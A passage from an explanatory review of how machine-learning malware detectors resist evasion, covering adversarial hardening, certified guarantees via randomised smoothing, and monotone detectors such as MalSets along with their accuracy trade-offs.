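For DCRat, one round of hardening had almost no effect. The tool produced 155 evasive samples in each of three rounds, then suddenly could produce no more, so a developer who stopped after the second round might have concluded that hardening didn't work. Repeating the attack until it fails takes little effort and guards against this mistake, and none of the detectors lost accuracy on unmodified files.

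The near-perfect final results need more caution. Jurečková and colleagues used 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files. If so, the 1.9% for Strab is a single file, and the average of 3,118 queries for a successful attack on the hardened Strab detector, up from 31, comes from that file alone. They also trained and tested with the same tool, which was the easiest way to overestimate protection in REPLICANT's experiments, and did not test on later malware.

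### What a guarantee covers

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind can get detected malware past it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define this precisely. Let *M* be a list of changes, *φ* the features, *f* the score and *τ* the threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever an attacker can turn program *P* into *P*′ with changes from *M*,

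*f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≥ *τ* implies *f*(*φ*(*P*′)) ≥ *τ*.

Malware that the detector flags therefore stays flagged, however many of the listed changes the attacker makes. The definition does not cover changes missing from the list, or malware that the detector failed to flag before any changes were made.

Another kind of guarantee covers every small change to a file. It usually relies on randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many randomly altered copies of the file, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the copies by deleting bytes at random.

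Suppose the system deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5% and an attacker replaces 128 bytes. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced bytes is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, so the attack can affect at most 47% of the copies. If the detector flagged 99% of the copies before the attack, it must still flag at least 52% afterwards, and the verdict stands. (The probabilities are only an illustration.)

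Applied to MalConv, the method had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of test files the verdict was correct and no combination of up to 128 byte insertions, deletions and replacements could change it. The proof holds only with high probability because the system estimates the vote from a sample of copies. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as minor, while Gimenez and colleagues call it significant.

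The larger problem is that 128 bytes is very little. MalGuise's 5% limit lets an attacker add about 50,000 bytes to a one-megabyte program. Malware only has to keep working, so its author has no reason to keep the changes small.

Smoothing can also work on features. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, or *Position* (2025) for short, gives the usual formula for a system that adds normally distributed noise to the input. With two classes it reduces to

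*r* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the size of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the winning share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The verdict can't change if the features move by less than *r* in total distance.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to EMBER's features for Windows files. In their example, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, *p* is 0.78 and *σ* is 0.3, so *r* is about 0.23. If a feature is a plain count, such as the number of sections in the file, raising it by one moves the file a distance of 1, far outside the guarantee.

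It is also doubtful that the guarantee holds within that distance, because the formula assumes noise on the whole input, while Giri and colleagues blank out some groups of features and add noise to only some of the rest. Their smoothed detector was as accurate as an ordinary one (99.81% against 99.75%), but this was on a random split of the files. When they rewrote real malware with a tool that changes its code, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% and the smoothed one 99.86%. The smoothed detector had a clear advantage only when they added artificial noise to the features.

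### Detectors that additions cannot fool

A guarantee against unlimited additions is more useful, since most of the Android attacks described so far only add code. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector has this guarantee if the attacker's changes can never lower any feature's value and raising a feature's value can never lower the score. Detectors that meet the second condition are called monotone.

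The proof requires both conditions. Several of EMBER's features are proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs, and adding text to a file lowers the proportions of bytes that the text doesn't contain. On these features, a monotone neural network withstood eight attacks for only 71.5% of malware samples. On 40 features that the group chose because attackers would struggle to lower their values, monotone detectors withstood every attack.

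The monotone detectors were worse at detecting malware. On the 40 features, they had an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 and 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing, while ordinary versions of the same two models reached 0.90 and 0.92. An ordinary random forest on those features scored 0.95 and withstood the attacks for 98.5% of samples, though without any guarantee. Careful choice of features may therefore provide much of the practical benefit, although each attack had only 60 seconds per file.

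MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues introduce in *More Is Never Less*, gives up less. It processes an Android app's strings in three steps:

1. A general text model and a small neural network turn each string into a list of numbers.
2. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the largest number found among all the app's strings.
3. It multiplies these numbers by weights that are never negative and adds them up to get the score.

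Suppose a malicious app has two strings with the lists (2.0, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5), and the weights are 1 and 2. The largest numbers in the first and second positions are 2.0 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × 2.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0. Adding a harmless string with the list (0.4, 0.2) leaves the score unchanged, and adding one with (0.1, 0.9) instead raises it to 3.8. In Drebin, by contrast, a harmless string can have a negative weight and cancel out a suspicious one.

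If *S* is the set of strings in an app and *o* is any set of added strings, the guarantee is

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

None of the five attacks got any detected malware past MalSets, even with full access. Its weights are non-negative, so additions to malware that it detects can't make it miss that malware. This guarantee should also cover REPLICANT's additions, and it holds for new pieces of harmless code, which defeated adversarial training. It also holds after retraining, because every monthly version has non-negative weights. A new version can still miss malware that the old one caught, but not because of additions.

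The drawback of a monotone detector is that harmless behaviour cannot lower an app's score. If a harmless app contains every string found in a malicious one, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. This problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used the usual 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used every string. MalSets uses every string, and its F1 was 0.384, 20% lower than the 0.481 of a version without the restriction on weights. An earlier monotone detector, built from decision trees, lost 37%. Monotone versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin that the group built for comparison lost 23% and 65%.

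Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware has been adapted to evade the detector. The table gives F1 over 30 months of active learning, with no attack and with the greedy attack applied to every malicious app. In the last column, the attacker also kept adding code until the detector's confidence was high enough that analysts would not check the app.

| Detector | No attack | Every malicious app attacked | Attacked and hidden from analysts |
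|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| MalSets without the restriction | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Earlier monotone decision trees | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |

The restriction lowers F1 by 0.097 when there are no attacks. When every malicious app is attacked, MalSets has an F1 only 0.017 higher than the best detector without a guarantee, or 0.043 higher if the attacker also hides from the analysts. An operator who expects only a few malware authors to target the detector would get a higher F1 without the restriction.

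The guarantee also covers only additions to an app. An attacker who encrypts a suspicious web address or replaces a system call removes evidence from the app, which can lower its score. Herzog and colleagues didn't test such changes. They also warn that the design doesn't prevent poisoning. An attacker could put typical malware strings into harmless apps so that the next update gives those strings less weight.
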